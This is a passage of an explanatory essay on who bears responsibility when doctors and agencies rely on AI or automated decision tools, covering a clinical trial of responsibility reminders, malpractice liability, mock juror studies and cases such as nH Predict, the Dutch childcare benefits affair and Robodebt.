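The study began with 105 licensed doctors in China and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam, half easy and half difficult. For each case, the doctor gave a first diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, doctors could change their own.

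The four groups of 24 differed in what they read about responsibility. The control group read nothing about it. A second group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and a third that doctors and AI developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control in points (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap |
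|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, though the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss. Doctors who shared responsibility equally may have done worse. The dynamic reminders helped doctors get about one more case in every eight right.

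The calibration gap measures the difference between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The dynamic group's gap of 0.04 is too small to be the average of the gaps for individual answers, because doctors in that group got 28% of cases wrong and would have needed almost no confidence in nearly every wrong answer. The gap makes more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy. On that reading, average confidence was about 76% in the dynamic group and 74% in the control group, so the dynamic group was better calibrated mainly because its answers were more accurate. The equal group was about 88% confident and only 50% accurate.

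Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure this. Another result makes their explanation less certain. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with ChatGPT and changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and did both more often than the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups began with similar accuracy but finished 22 points apart. The dynamic group may have been better at choosing which answers to change. Comparing ChatGPT's accuracy in the cases where each group changed its answer would help test this.

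The experiment is small, and nobody in it could harm a patient or face a lawsuit, so the on-screen statements it tested may affect people differently from real liability. After exclusions, every group had exactly 24 doctors. Simple randomisation would produce this less than once in 900 tries, so the recruitment platform may have filled quotas. Doctors in the full and equal groups also saw reminders, which suggests that a reminder alone is not enough. Even so, the trial can't show whether the dynamic version worked because it mentioned responsibility or because it encouraged doctors to look again.

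Liu and Wu warn that doctors may start to ignore the reminders over time. In the screening clinic, where most flags are false, a good radiologist would disagree with the model about 90 times a day. If a reminder appeared each time, the radiologist would soon click it away out of habit. The clinic could show the reminder only when a radiologist dismisses one of the highest scores, which happens about 12 times a day in the schedule.

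### Who should do what

Responsibility statements work best when they give people duties they can carry out. For each step in using the tool, a hospital can ask who would see a problem and who could fix it. Whoever can fix the problem should be responsible for doing so, and if someone else would see it first, that person should be responsible for reporting it.

| Duty | Who can see a problem | Who can change it | Who holds the duty |
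|---|---|---|---|
| Choose training data and check labels | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Publish error rates by patient group and known weaknesses | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Test the model on local patients | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Set the threshold and decide which cases a person judges | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Design the screen so that rejecting an output is easy | Reviewer | Developer | Developer |
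| Train reviewers and give them enough time | Reviewer and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Examine the case and consider what the model doesn't know | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Record the final judgement and the reason for it | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Monitor errors and overrides by group | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Repair the model and warn other customers | Developer and deployer | Developer | Developer |
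| Stop using the tool when it is unsafe | Reviewer and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Some of these duties shift to whoever has the power to carry them out. If the developer fixes the threshold and won't let the hospital change it, the developer should be responsible for it. A hospital that retrains the model on its own records takes on the developer's duty to check the labels. A doctor who buys a tool for a small practice is both deployer and reviewer, but may have too few patients to test it, so the developer or a professional body would have to supply the test evidence.

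The hospital should put the developer's duties in the contract, including a deadline for answering reports of errors and a requirement to announce updates in advance. It should refuse any clause that makes it pay for faults only the developer can fix. The AMA calls establishing accountability the first step in adopting AI, and its guide for health systems also covers how to assess vendors and monitor the tools.

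The hospital needs to name a person responsible for each of the deployer's duties, because "the deployer" may be a purchasing department that has no contact with the radiologists. A radiologist who has seen the model miss four cancers in similar women needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs access to the pooled records and the authority to switch the software off.

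## Working out who answers after harm

Some patients will be harmed even in a hospital that has assigned every duty. An inquiry has to establish what went wrong before anyone can decide who should answer for it. Investigators who examine only the doctor who signed off on the decision may miss problems with the model, the data or the workload.

### The order of an inquiry

Before doing anything else, the hospital should save the model version, the threshold, the exact input images and data, everything shown on the reviewer's screen and the time of each action. An update can change a score, so running today's version on an old mammogram doesn't prove what score the radiologist saw. The hospital should also stop automatically deleting logs and ask the developer for a working copy of the old version. If that copy gives a different score from the one in the log, the fault may lie between the model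 and the screen, as it did in Allegheny County.

Investigators then need to establish whether the output was wrong. This is simple if the software reported no bleeding on a scan that plainly shows some. But a predicted risk of 2% isn't wrong just because the predicted event happened. To judge a probability, investigators have to check what happened to many patients with similar scores. For an image, they should ask experts who don't know the outcome to read it among ordinary cases, because people who know where a tumour later appeared can find signs that nobody would have noticed before.

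If the output was wrong, the hospital can test whether a competent reviewer would have caught the error by adding the case to other radiologists' normal lists, with the same screen and the same number of minutes. If 18 out of 20 catch the error, the original radiologist made an unusual mistake, but if only 3 do, a different radiologist would probably have missed it too. The hospital can repeat the test with the output hidden to see whether the output misled people, and with more time to see whether the workload was to blame.

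The last step of the inquiry should be to examine the pooled data on similar patients. Investigators should work out when those data would first have revealed the fault, who held them then and whose job it was to check them. A manager who never met the patient may have had the best chance of preventing the harm.

A court also has to decide whether better conduct would have prevented the patient's injury. A hospital that wants to avoid further injuries should fix the fault either way.

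### Eight situations in malpractice law

US malpractice law compares a doctor's care with the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have provided. Courts have rarely considered how AI advice affects this comparison, so the table applies the ordinary rules. In the table's example, a doctor must choose between a standard drug and an unusual one. One will help the patient and the other will cause harm. A model recommends one of the two drugs.

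| Model recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Standard drug | Right | Rejects it | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Standard drug | Wrong | Follows it | Comes to harm | No |
| Standard drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |
| Unusual drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Unusual drug | Right | Rejects it | Comes to harm | No |
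| Unusual drug | Wrong | Follows it | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Unusual drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |

The doctor is at risk only after prescribing the unusual drug and harming the patient. What the model recommended makes no difference.

Liability can discourage doctors from following good advice. Suppose a model recommends an unusual drug over the standard one for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows it every time harms 20 patients, all of whom may have a strong claim. Always prescribing the standard drug harms 80 patients but is legally safer for the doctor, because none of them has a strong claim.

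The rule works better when the model is bad. If the model were right about only 30 of the 100, the standard drug would harm 30 patients and the unusual one would harm 70. A doctor usually can't tell from a single recommendation how good the model is, and there is normally more evidence for standard care. The rule does the most damage when trials have shown that the model's unusual advice is reliable but most doctors have not yet changed their habits.

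The standard of care can also change. Many US courts protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession. Once enough doctors accept a tool's advice, this principle could protect both those who follow it and those who keep to the older treatment. Professional guidelines could speed up the change.

### What mock jurors think of overrides

Jurors may be more lenient than the law towards a doctor who followed AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, accepting the advice lowered the doctor's risk of liability compared with rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly lower the risk. Participants found it fairly reasonable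 to follow either standard care or the AI's advice. However, real jurors also hear expert witnesses, and most cases never reach a jury.

Radiologists may miss something that the software flagged. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or cancer. Jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged the abnormality, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). They were less likely to side with the patient when they knew the AI's error rates.

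Some extra blame is reasonable, since a flag gives the radiologist more evidence. But in a second experiment, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), jurors' judgements also depended on the order of work. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

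| How the radiologist worked | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, knowing about the flag | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Read it without AI, then again with the flag | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The radiologist had the same flag and made the same mistake in both versions, but the one who read twice had an extra chance to find the bleed. Participants may have seen the unaided reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

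The experiment tested one written case online, without lawyers or jury discussion. It also can't show what jurors would think if the AI had missed the bleed too. A record of both answers could even count against a radiologist who spotted the bleed unaided and then dismissed it because the software had found none.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the software. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag, the record shows that they overrode a correct warning, while an unnecessary recall is less likely to lead to a serious lawsuit. The earlier recall threshold of 10% was based on a missed cancer being nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss feel 12 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 13, or 7.7%. In the screening example, a flag alone raises a woman's risk to 8.3%, so the radiologist would now recall her even if the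 image gave no further reason to.

Telling jurors the error rates could reduce this pressure. In that example, 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, so a juror who knows this can see why radiologists dismiss most of them. Reading each image twice may also help, but it takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls this a trade-off that each practice must weigh for itself.

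### A heart screening in Alabama

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme of up to 31 tests, licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal".

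The report labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's two doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson's death, and that he did not believe HeartWise had received the images.

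According to Bettelheim, a licence protected the developer in this case. The Alabama Supreme Court's judgment of May 2023, reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, shows that the licence helped to defeat the negligence claim against HeartWise because it left final decisions about patients to the clinic. But the court treated entering the data correctly and using accurate rules as HeartWise's responsibilities, and Sampson's widow had not alleged that it failed in either. The judgment therefore doesn't show that such a licence would protect a developer whose software was wrong.

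HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its advertising, which the court revived. There was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because the lower court had dismissed them without being asked to.

The clinic had the best chance of preventing the death by having someone interpret the film or by sending Sampson to a cardiologist. The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using a programme designed for people in their fifties on a man of 29, and said he was not criticising HeartWise. The court ordered nobody to pay compensation and sent the surviving claims back to the lower court.

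The software compared test results with set protocols, and the judgment does not describe it as machine learning. A diagnostic model could still fail in the same way. The word "normal" described a limited set of measurements, but the patient took it to mean that his heart was healthy.

### UnitedHealth's coverage refusals

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other patients are suing the company. They allege that it replaced doctors' decisions with nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care.

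UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only the company's medical directors, who are doctors, can refuse coverage on medical grounds, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 122 of these directors and about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it. The coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review each patient's stay.

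Even on this account, the model could affect refusals. A patient whose stay is reviewed on day 15 can lose coverage earlier than one whose stay is reviewed on day 25, even if the deciding doctor never sees the model's estimate. Potter also cites reporting that naviHealth told staff in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, staff had a strong reason not to override the model's projection.

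The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that the figure is the share of refusals reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Among 100,000 patients refused coverage, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. The share may be lower than 90%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Independent doctors could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of those refusals.

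A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court could therefore decide them without ruling on whether the refusals were medically justified or the model was accurate.

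The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the model's goals, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The company must also produce pay, performance and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations about care. But it can withhold the model's data, rules and source code, which investigators would need to find out why an estimate was wrong.

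The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model caused the rise, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time.

The filings that Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists up to 18 September 2026 include no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because the court asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

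If the allegations are true, the medical directors could have stopped individual refusals, and managers could have acted on the high rate of reversals. So far, families like Lokken's have borne the cost. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers propose repaying part of the premiums as one measure of compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores.

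The reviewer could not tell whether a score reflected a missing document or the applicant's nationality. The model was only part of the problem, because the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back for a small mistake. A parent could owe tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature. A more accurate model would have selected different parents, but the authority would still have treated them the same way.

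Several people and institutions could have stopped the harm. A legal adviser at the tax authority warned in 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and recommended compensation, but managers did not act on the advice. The national ombudsman also criticised the authority that year. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019, and parliament had passed the strict law on which they were based.

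The Dutch tax authority blamed the parents for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state now pays recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and taxpayers fund both the fine and the compensation. Some parents had already lost their homes or jobs when the money came.

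### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation rather than a trained model, but it shows what can happen when an agency removes a human check. From 2015, the government took each benefit claimant's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the claimant had reported every two weeks.

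Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while unemployed. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were unemployed. Officials had previously investigated such differences themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

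Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would not be consistent with the law. From 2017, tribunal members told the government in individual cases that such debts had no legal basis. Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme at either point, but it continued until the government conceded a test case in November 2019.

A royal commission in 2023 blamed ministers and senior public servants, but the public paid for their decisions, as in the Netherlands. In a settlement that a court approved in 2021, the government agreed to refund about A$750 million, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

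### A missed cancer traced to each party

An invented case shows how the inquiry works when several people contributed to the harm. A clinic sends a mammogram to a second radiologist if the model estimates the risk of cancer at 2% or more. The hospitals that supplied the training data had recorded 90% of cancers in group A but 60% of those in group B, because many women in group B went elsewhere for their diagnosis. The model can use the images to tell the groups apart.

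A woman in group B has an image with a true risk of 3%. The model predicts 0.6 × 3%, or 1.8%, so only one radiologist reads it. A woman in group A with an equally suspicious image would have scored 2.7% and had two readers. The radiologist looks at the group B woman's image for 45 seconds with the low score on the screen and clears her. Fourteen months later, she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer.

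The saved version of the model reproduces the 1.8%, so the screen showed what the model produced. One cancer doesn't prove the score wrong, because 18 in every 1,000 women with this score should have cancer. The investigators use the national cancer registry to follow 2,000 women in group B with about the same score. They would expect 36 cancers if the score were accurate, but they find 60, far more than chance would explain.

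They then ask 60 radiologists from other clinics to read the woman's images among ordinary cases, 20 under each set of conditions:

| Conditions | Radiologists who recalled her |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds, score visible | 6 of 20 |
| Three minutes, score visible | 14 of 20 |
| Three minutes, score hidden | 16 of 20 |

Most competent radiologists would have missed the cancer in the time the clinic allowed. The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to show that the score misled anyone.

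The developer had tested the model on records from the same hospitals, where it appeared perfectly calibrated. But the developer knew these records left out diagnoses made elsewhere, and could have used the registry to find them. The clinic could also have discovered the problem, but nobody there had the job of checking. A year before the woman's visit, it had screened 1,000 women in group B with similar scores. The registry already showed 30 cancers among them instead of the expected 18, and an excess that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

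| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that supplied the data | Many diagnoses were missing | Tell the developer |
| Developer | Scores for group B could be too low | Correct the labels or warn the clinic |
| Clinic | Group B had too many cancers at low scores, and readings were rushed | Send more images to two readers and allow more time |
| Radiologist | What the image showed in 45 seconds | Recall the woman, or report that the time was too short |

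The radiologist should explain the reading to the patient but deserves little blame. The developer and the clinic should answer for most of the harm, because each failed to check something it could have checked.

In a negligence claim, however, the woman must usually show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. With correct labels, she would have scored 3% and had a second reader. If each radiologist had a 30% chance of noticing the cancer in 45 seconds, there would have been a 51% chance that at least one of the two noticed it (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The true chance would be lower if the same tumours are hard for everyone to see, or higher if the 3% score made the radiologists look more carefully. With three minutes, one radiologist would have had about a 70% chance. Her claim against the clinic is therefore easier to prove than one against the developer, although the developer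 made the original error.

She also has to show how the delay harmed her. The harm is fairly clear if she now needs chemotherapy that she would otherwise have avoided. If the delay cut her chance of survival from 90% to 75%, an English court would generally refuse compensation for the lost chance, while courts in many US states could award some.

Other women in group B may still be in danger, because a score of 1.2% in that group corresponds to a true risk of 2%, the clinic's threshold for a second reader. The clinic should find every woman in the group who scored between 1.2% and 2% and was cleared by a single radiologist, and have a second radiologist read her images.
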